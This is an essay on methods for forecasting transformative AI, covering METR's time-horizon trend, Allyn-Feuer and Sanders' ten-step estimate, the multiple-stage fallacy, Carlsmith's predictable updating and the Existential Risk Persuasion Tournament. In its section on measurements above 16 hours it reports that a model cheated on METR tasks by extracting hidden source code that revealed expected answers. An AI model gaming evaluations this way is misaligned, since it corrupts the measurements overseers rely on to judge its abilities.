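A prior taken from reference classes leaves out what AI systems can do now. Forecasters account for this by extending measured trends, by multiplying the probabilities of the steps a technology needs, or by building models that mix data with judgement. These methods have led careful people to very different answers. Extending one trend suggests that in 2027 or 2028 AI will be able to do a month of software work, while multiplying the probabilities in one chain of steps puts the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%.

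### METR's time horizon

Many forecasts of early AGI lean on METR's time horizon. METR gives AI systems 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take skilled people anything from a second to more than 20 hours. It then fits a curve to each system's results:

chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. That chance is 50% when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. AI systems usually finish such tasks much faster than a person would, so the horizon isn't the length of time they can work alone.

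Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, had a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours but an 80% horizon of only 3.1 hours. METR claimed only that the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours.

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the wait until AI can do month-long tasks is

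months = doubling time × log₂(167 / present horizon)

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found a doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR's more recent data give about four. Getting from 16 hours to 167 takes 3.4 doublings, and getting there from 3.1 hours takes 5.8:

| Present horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
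|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (50% success) | 14 months | 24 months |
| 3.1 hours (80% success) | 23 months | 40 months |

Counted from April 2026, these dates run from June 2027 to August 2029. The original seven-month trend line reached a month of work in 2030, according to one of the paper's main authors, who set out its limitations for METR (January 2026).

The starting point matters less than the doubling time. If the true horizon is 8 hours instead of 16, month-long tasks arrive one doubling later, a delay of only four or seven months. The doubling time depends on the year in which the trend line starts. METR's update of January 2026 gave 196 days for the trend since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Starting from 16 hours, those rates lead to month-long tasks in about 22, 15 and 10 months.

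Some of the apparent acceleration came from changes to the test. When METR added and replaced tasks for that update, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although most of the AI systems were the same. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

An extrapolation also assumes that whatever drove the trend will continue. This is a reasonable default, and simple extrapolation has beaten many individual experts in forecasting research. But *METR Time Horizons* put the recent rate at about tenfold a year and forecast that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been getting quick gains from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Such gains would be harder to get once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of their computing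 budgets, because a company can easily multiply a small part of its budget by ten, but not a large part.

### Measurements above 16 hours

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long and none takes more than 30 hours, so a forecast about month-long tasks concerns work more than five times as long as anything in the test. METR also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

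Horizon estimates can behave strangely when a model nears the limit of what the test can measure. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours, although it sometimes failed very easy tasks. METR (March 2026) changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's record, but its horizon fell to 9 hours, because the failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently and cross 50% at a longer task length. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the horizon to just over 7 hours. METR concluded that the choice of tasks created more uncertainty than any of these decisions about method, often a factor of two in either direction.

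Cheating can make a model's measured time horizon almost meaningless. METR (June 2026) detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Metavert lists three results for this model: about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, about 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. If the time horizon doubles every four months, AI would be able to do month-long tasks in 16 months based on the first result and in five months based on the second. Based on the third, it can do them already. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

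METR has since run harder evaluations, which included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents them, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also describes them. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on work that needs judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

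The trend seems to have continued for longer tasks, at least where a computer can check the answer. The results on open-ended tasks are a reason not to assume that "a month of work" covers every kind of work. An engineer might spend a month deciding what to build, and no automatic check can mark that decision right or wrong.

### From a test score to a changed society

Time horizons also vary a lot between kinds of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an AI has to use a computer by looking at the screen. One of the measure's authors put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. By itself, this variation is a weaker objection than it sounds, because METR found similar exponential trends in other areas, and with a four-month doubling time even a hundredfold gap amounts to a delay of only about 27 months.

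A more serious problem is that being able to do a task may change very little. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. Among developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, saved code changes rose by 180%, projects worked on by 50%, and software releases by only 30%. New apps also became more common in most of the four large app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the marketplaces.

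Demirer and colleagues' explanation is that people still have to review the code and decide what to release. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If code (c) and review (r) both start at 1 and have equal weight, this gives

output = (½c⁻³ + ½r⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code raises output by 21%. An unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%, because review limits output. Doubling both code and review doubles output. The equal weights are only for illustration, but the limit exists for any weights as long as review needs people.

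The study was not a randomised experiment, so developers who adopt AI may differ from those who don't. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to coding tools without AI. They couldn't measure quality directly, and they had no data on the software that businesses write for their own use. Still, the gap between 180% and 30% is large enough that forecasters should be cautious about treating a better coding score as a sign that the economy is about to change.

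It is much weaker evidence that the economy won't change. The formula gives a ceiling only while people do the reviewing. If AI learned to review well, it would give far larger gains. AI could also transform society by speeding up AI research before it has much effect on the app stores.

Between August and October 2026, METR looked for signs that AI was speeding up model development at Anthropic. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that METR concluded the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. In informal polls, employees had guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because one person's speedup doesn't equal the company's.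 Here too, large gains on individual tasks may have produced a smaller gain overall.

A doubling in the pace of AI research would matter more for a forecast of transformation than even a large number of new apps. But Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so readers largely have to trust METR's judgement. The measure of progress also covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR warned that it might exaggerate the improvement.

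AI has done less well in everyday work than extrapolations from METR's trend would suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam used data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He found that AI handled much shorter tasks in real research than the extrapolations implied, and that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success had grown far more slowly between June and October. Four months is a short period, and the tasks employees give an AI aren't a random sample of their work. But for a question about real work, direct observation deserves more weight than a test score, so Naam's findings should lower confidence in the dates in the table above.

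Even a perfect benchmark score may leave it unclear whether a system is AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with specialised software, and 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software. The organisers said that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI, because their closed puzzles leave out much of the real world's complexity.

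### Ten steps to transformative AGI

A forecaster can also work backwards from the event, list everything that has to happen first and multiply the chances. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, did this for an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. By transformative AGI they meant AI that can do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour and that companies have already deployed at scale. Each percentage below assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

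| Step, by 2043 | Chance | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| Delay caused by AI doesn't derail it | 90% | 0.67% |
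| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

Most of the reduction comes from the first five rows, which bring the estimate down to about 1%. The lowest figure, 16%, depends on how much computing an AGI would need. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and thought an AGI might need up to 10,000 times more or less than that. They also estimated that hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain and would improve by a factor of 100 at most. Someone who changed the 16% to 60% and kept everything else would get 1.5%.

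Their estimate applies only to their definition. AI could be transformative in Karnofsky's sense without large numbers of cheap robots or the ability to do nearly every job, so the 0.4% isn't an estimate of how likely that is.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some readers would distrust any estimate of this form. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016), Yudkowsky argued that people can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. His main example was a 2015 article by the election forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or 1.6% overall. By the following March, Trump had passed four of the stages. At 50% each, his chance of passing the last two was 25%, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

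The first mistake Yudkowsky described is to treat the stages as independent. Suppose a candidate has a 90% chance of being ordinary and a 10% chance of being exceptionally strong. An ordinary candidate has a 50% chance of winning each of six stages, and a strong one has a 90% chance. The average chance of winning the first stage is 54%, and raising that to the sixth power gives a 2.5% chance of winning all six. The correct figure is 6.7%, because a candidate who keeps winning is probably a strong one. After four wins, the chance of winning the last two is 55%. Yudkowsky thought that even people who know this find it hard to raise their estimates far enough when they only imagine the early wins.

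Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection. They assumed success at the earlier steps, which made their 46% for chips and power, for example, much higher than it would otherwise have been. They also pointed out that the adjustment can go the other way, since governments are more likely to regulate AI, or go to war over it, if AGI is close. This shows that they considered the problem, but not that they adjusted enough. If people had already found the algorithms, made them learn faster than humans and got them running for less than $25 an hour, most of today's expectations about AI would have turned out to be too pessimistic, probably including those about robots.

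An estimate can also be too low because it leaves out alternative routes. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders kept their steps general so that no particular design was necessary. But the steps can also compensate for one another. Better algorithms need fewer chips, and a very capable AI could make do with clumsier robots. Suppose a project succeeds if the total of five independent scores is above average. Its chance of success is 50%, but someone who requires each score to be above average will calculate 1/32, or about 3%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for trade-offs between software and hardware within the cost step, but giving each obstacle its own row makes it easy to miss other trade-offs. They also included the chance that a war would delay AGI, but not the chance that one would speed it up by making governments spend more.

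Finally, people are reluctant to give high probabilities. To reach 10% over ten steps, a forecaster must give each step about 79% on average, and to reach 50%, about 93%. Someone who has learned to beware of overconfidence may hesitate to write down 93% ten times. But ten cautious answers of 60% multiply to about 0.6%, a very confident forecast that the event won't happen.

Defenders of the method reply that the multiplication is correct as long as the probabilities are conditional, so a critic should say which of them is too low. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invited readers to substitute their own numbers. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate of the chance that cryonics would work was Yudkowsky's other example, responded in *Multiple Stage Fallacy* (jefftk 2016). He thought that two examples were too few to establish a fallacy, and noted that businesses routinely multiply the probabilities of successive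 steps to estimate how many visitors will become customers. One commenter, who had taken part in a large forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters used the method all the time.

The defenders are right that "fallacy" is too strong a word. Silver's forecast is a single case that Yudkowsky chose after it had gone wrong, so it is weak evidence of how often the method fails, just as Rutherford's remark is weak evidence about physicists. Listing the steps also helps people find where they disagree. Two people whose estimates are 0.4% and 20% may discover that most of the gap comes from their assumptions about the cost of computing.

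The final 0.4% is still hard to accept as an overall probability. Suppose someone agrees with every row but thinks the framework might be wrong in one of the ways above. If it is wrong, they would give transformative AGI a 20% chance. To keep their overall estimate below 1%, they would have to be about 97% sure that the framework is right. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders have relevant expertise, and Sanders won a top prize in a technology forecasting tournament, but nobody has tested ten-step forecasts of this kind often enough to justify that much confidence.

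### Models built on judgement

In early 2026 a critic made a similar complaint about forecasts that AGI will arrive soon, arguing that many rest on stories, improvised models and evidence about something else, such as coding tests offered as proof of progress in every field. The critic compared the models to local politicians' budgets for a new railway. Supporters assume many passengers, opponents assume few, and an ordinary voter can't easily tell which assumptions are reasonable. If a model multiplies three such inputs, and each could plausibly be half or double the chosen value, the highest answer is 64 times the lowest.

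The model behind *AI 2027* and its successors have this weakness. A co-author of METR's time horizon paper noted that a single parameter, which sets how quickly growth in the horizon accelerates, can move the forecast date of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050. There is little data on it. A reader who sees only the central date can't tell how much it depends on measurements and how much on the value chosen for that parameter.

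Others reply that forecasters can't avoid judgement when data are thin. A government that must decide now whether to prepare for something can't wait for thirty years of records. The critic also relied on judgement when comparing a godlike AI to the alchemists' attempts to make gold from lead, since no dataset shows that the comparison is a good one.

The critic is right that putting a guess into a spreadsheet does not make it stronger evidence. The critic's advice to distrust any model without academic consensus behind it is less helpful, because there is no academic consensus for late AGI dates either. Someone who rejects every model and then assumes that life in 2045 will be much like today has also made a forecast and has to defend it.

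A judgement-based model is more useful if forecasters vary each uncertain input and publish the full range of results. If one parameter can move the result by 22 years, they should report a range, such as 2028 to 2050, and name the parameter. Other people can then argue about its value or try to measure it, which they can't do with an unexplained feeling that AGI is close.

### Would it look different if the claim were false?

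Whatever the input, a forecaster can ask how likely it would have been if the claim were false. Take the claim that AI will transform society by 2040, with a prior of 10%. The percentages here are invented, and readers may want to change them:

| What the forecaster sees | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gripping scenario of how it happens | 95% | 95% | 1 | 10% |
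| A ten-step calculation that gives less than 1% | 80% | 90% | 0.89 | 9% |
| METR's horizon on software tasks quadruples in a year | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 15% |
| Software releases and use grow severalfold in three years | 50% | 10% | 5 | 36% |

The low product hardly moves the estimate because, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged, multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low result. A sceptic could have reached a low figure whether or not AGI was coming. The facts behind a particular row can be much stronger evidence. If engineers showed that chips couldn't become more than 100 times cheaper to run, that would move the estimate more than the final percentage does.

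A longer time horizon gets a modest ratio because many sceptics also expect AI to keep improving at tasks that a computer can check. Rising use of software gets a higher ratio because it would surprise a sceptic who expects human bottlenecks to persist. It would still be far from proof, since a boom in software could leave most of the economy unchanged.

METR's chart, a model that takes its starting point from the chart, and an article that extends the chart to 2028 all use the same measurements, so they are not independent evidence. Someone who multiplies the odds by 1.6 for each source will move from 10% to 31%, but the measurements support multiplying only once, which gives 15%.

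## Checking a present belief against what one expects to learn

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, many people who had not been worried about AI became worried. That was reasonable for anyone surprised by how good it was, but some of them had expected AI to improve about this fast, so they learned little from the release. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the same reaction in himself in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He had expected language models to improve quickly, yet part of him was still surprised when he first used the new ones.

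Carlsmith gave an even clearer example from April 2023, when a paper described 25 AI characters who lived in a simulated town and held a Valentine's Day party. He had been wondering whether we live in a computer simulation, and the paper made this feel more likely. But a friend had told him months earlier that such programs were coming, and he hadn't doubted it, so his feeling changed although he had learned almost nothing.

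Carlsmith recommends asking in advance what one expects to see, and how probable the claim will seem afterwards. Someone who expects to become much more convinced when they see something they already expect has made a mistake, either in their current belief or in how they imagine reacting later.

### Today's probability is an average

Yudkowsky derived the rule behind this in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. A claim H can be true together with an observation E or true without it, so

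P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E)

A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have after seeing new evidence, weighted by the chance of each result. If today's probability is below that average, the forecaster already has a reason to raise it.

An observation can't support a claim unless its absence would count against the claim. Yudkowsky's example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. In 1631 Spee described how accusers took it as proof of guilt if a woman fled, and also if she stayed.

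The rule allows people to predict the direction in which their beliefs will probably change, though it is often misread as ruling this out. Suppose a voter is 99% sure that a candidate has won and is about to check the result in the newspaper. The voter's probability will almost certainly rise, but a 99% chance of rising by 1 point balances a 1% chance of falling by 99, so the average change is zero.

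A steady downward drift in a forecast with a deadline is not a sign of bias. Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, spread evenly over the period. If it has not arrived after a year, the forecaster should lower the estimate to about 9%, and can be 99% sure in advance of having to do this. In the other 1% of cases, the technology arrives and the probability jumps to 100%.

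### Imagining the strange branch

Carlsmith's main example concerns GPT-6, which was hypothetical in 2023. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". If it is, they give a 50% chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning that AI with goals its developers didn't intend kills everyone or permanently takes control from them. If it isn't, they give 10%. Their overall probability should be

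0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

From a distance, though, "scary smart" may be only a phrase. The same person might then guess a 20% chance of catastrophe in that case, without picturing such a system, and arrive at 18%:

| | Judged from a distance | Judged on meeting the system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 is scary smart (80% chance) | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-6 is not scary smart (20% chance) | 10% | 10% |
| Average | 18% | 42% |

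This mistake is subtler than the absurdity heuristic, because the person accepts that the strange thing will probably happen but judges its consequences as if it weren't quite real.

In principle, the mistake could cost them money. Suppose they agree today to sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe, with the sale going ahead only if GPT-6 is scary smart. They expect the ticket to be worth $20 in that case, so they expect a $10 profit. But if GPT-6 does turn out to be scary smart, they think the ticket is worth $50 and have to sell it for $30. Carlsmith sets aside the problem of collecting on such a bet. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so anyone who wrote down numbers like these in 2023 can now compare them with their actual reaction.

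Carlsmith found a similar problem in his own work. In 2021 he published a report that put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%. He also gave a 65% chance that people would develop the relevant kind of advanced AI by then. Since the catastrophe he had in mind required such AI, his chance of catastrophe given advanced AI was

5% / 65% ≈ 8%

He was therefore about 92% confident that humanity would be fine even with machines that outperformed people at science, strategy and persuasion. But when he imagined facing such machines, he expected to be much more frightened than that number implied. He decided that 5% was too low and soon more than doubled it. The division let him see that an estimate he had found easy to accept implied one he didn't believe, though it gave him no new evidence about AI.

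### How far a probability can be expected to rise

The averaging rule also limits large increases. Suppose a forecaster's probability is now p, and q is the chance that on some future date it will be at least x times as high. Even if it falls to zero in every other case, the average is at least q × xp. The average must equal p, so

q × xp ≤ p, and therefore q ≤ 1/x

This is a case of Markov's inequality. Nobody should think they have more than a 50% chance of doubling their probability by a given date, or more than a 10% chance of multiplying it by ten. The person at 18% should therefore see at most a 36% chance (18/50) of moving to 50%, but they will move there if GPT-6 is scary smart, which they consider 80% likely.

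Markov's inequality covers only a fixed date, and someone could go from 1% to 10% in 2028 and be back at 1% by 2030. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the same limit applies to the chance of *ever* reaching the higher number. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) gives a short proof, which stops tracking the probability when it first reaches that number. The average at that point is still p, so the argument above applies again.

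The limit is most demanding for people who give very low probabilities. Carlsmith considers a sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in five million:

| Later probability | Increase | Highest chance of ever reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 10,000-fold | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 50,000-fold | 1 in 50,000 |
| 20% | 1,000,000-fold | 1 in 1,000,000 |

If this sceptic already thought GPT-6 was more likely than not to be impressive, seeing that it is would not justify doubling the estimate. If the sceptic then feels that the chance is perhaps 1%, the system's impressiveness can't explain the change.

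The same reasoning applies to people who are waiting for a particular signal. Suppose someone puts the risk below 1 in 1,000 because no leading scientific journal has published the argument for it. They think there is a 10% chance that one will publish it within ten years, and that publication would raise their estimate above 1%. Since 10% of 1% is 1 in 1,000, their estimate should already be higher than that.

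People who are nearly certain of catastrophe face the same limit. Someone who puts catastrophe at 99.99% gives survival a 0.01% chance. If their estimate fell to 99%, that chance would be 100 times higher, so they should give such a fall at most a 1% chance of ever happening. One reader of the essay was puzzled that the rule doesn't seem to apply to falls, because a person at 10% can consistently have a 60% chance of halving their estimate to 5%, as long as they have a 40% chance of rising to 17.5%. The limit on a fall depends on how much it raises the probability that the claim is false. In this example, that probability rises only from 90% to 95%, so the fall could have a chance of up to 90/95, or about 95%.

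A forecaster who reaches a high probability for something that never happens hasn't necessarily made a mistake either. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026), in *Extreme-Path Benchmarks for Sequential Probability Forecasts*, calculated how often this should occur. If a probability starts at p and moves without jumps, and the event doesn't happen, the chance that the probability reached y at some point is

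[p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − y) / y]

About 9% of the events that start at a 1% probability and never happen should therefore reach 10% along the way. In a contest between two teams, if neither starts with more than a 90% chance of winning, the eventual loser should reach 90% about one time in nine.

Aldous (2013) points out in *Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability* that the rule is a theorem about conditional probabilities but only a hypothesis about the probabilities that people or markets produce. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner tested it on the live win probabilities that the broadcaster ESPN publishes. In 1,832 American football games, they found no clear departure from the rule. In 8,261 basketball games, eventual losers reached very high win probabilities too often. Peaks that should have occurred in at most 10% of games occurred in 13.1%. ESPN's basketball model may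 change its probabilities too much in response to events in a game, although flaws in the published data could also explain the result.

### A river with a waterfall

Evidence tends to move people towards the truth, so people should usually expect to become more confident in what they already believe. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely should expect to worry less over time. Carlsmith's 5% estimate seemed to imply that he would worry less, but he doubts he would have said so if asked.

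There are exceptions, and the AI researcher Katja Grace suggested one to him. A person in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles downstream. If there isn't one, a sign after a mile will say so. If there is, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them. Their chance of dying is 8% at the start, and then changes in one of three ways:

| Chance | After one mile | After two miles |
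|---|---|---|
| 20% | Sign: 0% | No waterfall: 0% |
| 72% | No sign: 10% | Small waterfall: 0% |
| 8% | No sign: 10% | Big waterfall: 100% |

The traveller can be 80% sure of becoming slightly more worried about something that probably won't happen. A rise from 8% to 10% multiplies the probability by 1.25, and 1/1.25 is 80%, the highest chance the limit allows for a rise of that size. If the traveller's probability rises to 50% when no sign appears, something other than the missing sign must explain it.

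Someone who thinks that AGI will probably arrive by 2070 and will probably be safe is in a similar position. As AGI gets closer, they should worry somewhat more. In 2021, Carlsmith could have justified raising his estimate of the risk from 5% to about 8% if he had learned for certain that advanced AI was coming. Raising it further would have required evidence that such AI was more dangerous than he had thought.

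The example works only if the traveller can't hear how big the waterfall is until they reach it. Carlsmith expects AI to provide at least some clues, though he accepts that things could look fairly safe until just before a disaster. He objects to people who count only the evidence of danger. In 2018 he overheard someone say they would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical ones for comfort. This is the same mistake the witches' accusers made. If catching a model deceiving its testers is evidence of danger, then looking hard for deception and finding none must be at least some evidence of safety.

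A single rise in estimates is weak evidence of bias. An expert panel whose members raised their estimates of AI's impact over nine months may simply have learned something. Bias would show up as later estimates that are higher than earlier ones on average across many questions. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies a similar test to language models, checking whether a model's starting belief predicts how that belief will change. A forecaster with a long enough record could run the same kind of test on their own estimates.

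Frequent swings in both directions are also suspicious. Carlsmith says that on some days he can't see how AI could go well, and on others the argument for catastrophe sounds oddly specific. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* that a Bayesian's beliefs should move, on average, only as much as their uncertainty falls. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p). Someone at 20% has an uncertainty of 0.16, and each ten-point change adds 0.01 to the movement. They should expect at most 16 such changes before the question is settled, so someone whose estimate moves by ten points every week is probably not responding to evidence. Grace suggested that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at a time. If so, an average over several days is probably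 a better estimate than any one day's number.

### Whether to trust the later reaction

The check shows that two numbers conflict, but not which one to change. A person who says 18% now and expects to say 50% later may be too calm today or too frightened later. Carlsmith gives the example of someone afraid of flying who knows that a crash will seem far more likely once they are on the plane. They shouldn't raise their estimate in advance, because they will be just as afraid on a safe flight as on one that crashes, which gives their fear a likelihood ratio of about 1.

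On AI, Carlsmith mostly trusts his later self, who will have seen more. He also thinks people grasp some things only up close. A young man going to war may agree that the trenches will be unpleasant, and a patient may always have known that everyone dies, but neither fully takes it in until he sees the trench or the scan. These examples seem to support taking a risk more seriously rather than thinking it more probable. Carlsmith himself says that a journalist may have the accurate casualty count while the soldier knows what a casualty means, and a forecast of casualties needs the count.

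There is also some reason to distrust strong reactions to a demonstration. According to *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), people read too much into weak evidence and too little into strong evidence. A demonstration of something the viewer already expected is weak evidence, however impressive it looks.

People can also react too little. Carlsmith notes that they sometimes stay calm when AI does something they had said would frighten them. Their calm is sometimes justified, because the achievement turned out to mean less than they had thought, as when computers beat people at chess. But they may also have imagined a stranger world, and when the machine arrives, their daily lives are much the same, so it doesn't feel like what they feared. Carlsmith thinks people should defer to a calmer later self as well as to a more frightened one. This is even-handed,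 but calm that comes from getting used to something is no better as evidence than the fear in a phobia.

One critic of the essay objected that people get no information from their future selves, so they should just consider the reasons they have now. The critic is right that an imagined reaction isn't evidence, but imagining it can still be useful if it reminds people of reasons they have neglected. They can ask what they expect to know later that would justify a forecast of 50%. One possible reason is "It can run a company without help", and they can estimate today how likely and how important that is. A feeling that the technology is real by then wouldn't justify a higher forecast. If they can't find a good reason for the increase, they should distrust the 50% and keep their present estimate of 18%.

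### Very small numbers and changes of mind

Carlsmith also imagined a questioner pressing someone for the probability that the next president will be a potato. The person says one in 10⁵⁰, then changes it to one in 10⁴⁰. The questioner objects that a good Bayesian would have thought such a large increase almost impossible, and that no evidence has arrived in the last second. The arithmetic is correct, but the complaint is silly because the person never had a considered probability and was only trying to say "no".

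Carlsmith thinks AI risk is a much more serious question than this, but that extreme numbers make the method fragile. The Forecasting Research Institute's public survey suggests he is right, since people's answers about extinction depended heavily on how the question was asked. If a person's estimate can change that much without new evidence, the 1/x limit is little help in working out what they should expect to learn. It is more useful for someone who has settled on a number such as 1% after considering the question in several forms.

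The limit should never stop anyone from correcting a mistake. Suppose the sceptic at one in five million sees something alarming and now thinks 20% is reasonable. Their earlier estimate implied at most a one in a million chance of this. It is far more likely that the earlier estimate was badly wrong, so they shouldn't lower the new one just to be consistent. Carlsmith treats his own change the same way. His 2021 estimate implied less than a 50% chance that he would ever double it, and he did so soon afterwards. He thinks it best to just say "oops", though he allows that he may have received enough new evidence to justify the change.

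### The cost of making feelings match

Carlsmith warned that making a catastrophe vivid isn't good for everyone. *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, written by a student in response, describes what happened when he began to feel what he already believed about AI, around the time he also took in that he would one day die. He became depressed, lost much of his motivation to work or help others, postponed exams and thought less clearly. He also examined his beliefs about AI more closely and thinks they improved somewhat, but he considered the improvement too small to justify the harm.

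This is one person's account, and he gave reasons why others might fare better. He had a history of obsessive rumination and was facing other difficulties at the time. He had also always been good at acting on beliefs he didn't feel, so he had little to gain. Another reader knew of more people whose mental health had suffered in this way. Carlsmith replied that how to handle such feelings and what they show about the truth are separate questions, and that both matter.

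The student suggested that some people should leave their feelings alone and rely on analysis, not that they should change their beliefs to avoid distress. They can do most of Carlsmith's check that way, since it takes no vivid imagination to divide 5% by 65% and ask whether 8% is a sensible answer.

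## How skilled forecasters and experts have judged AI

People who check their estimates carefully can still disagree widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The plan, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, was for the two groups to talk, compete in teams for prizes and converge on good predictions, but they hardly converged on AI.

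### Four months of discussion

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and climate change. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, announced questions about the next three years, the next ten, and thirty or more. Participants went through four stages of deliberation. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, FRI designed the incentives to encourage accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

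Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the medians for AI:

| Caused by AI before 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Human extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |

Experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for every potential cause of extinction, but the gap was much wider for AI than for nuclear or biological threats. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views.

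This is odd if each group respected the other. Two people who consider each other equally reliable should both revise their estimates when they learn they disagree. Taking the geometric mean of their forecasts would have brought both groups to about 1% for extinction. Since neither group revised its estimate, each must have thought the other's judgement on this question was worth very little.

Critics blamed the results on the tournament itself. One participant said that teams wrote fewer comments and messages as the months went by, and another hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never seen the arguments that AI could cause human extinction, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. FRI later ran a second study, partly to test these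 complaints.

### Thirty-eight answers

By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results, which FRI published in September 2025. AI had advanced faster than either group expected. These are the probabilities they had given to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
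|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In 2022, the superforecasters expected an AI system to win its first Olympiad gold in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. An AI system won gold in 2025.

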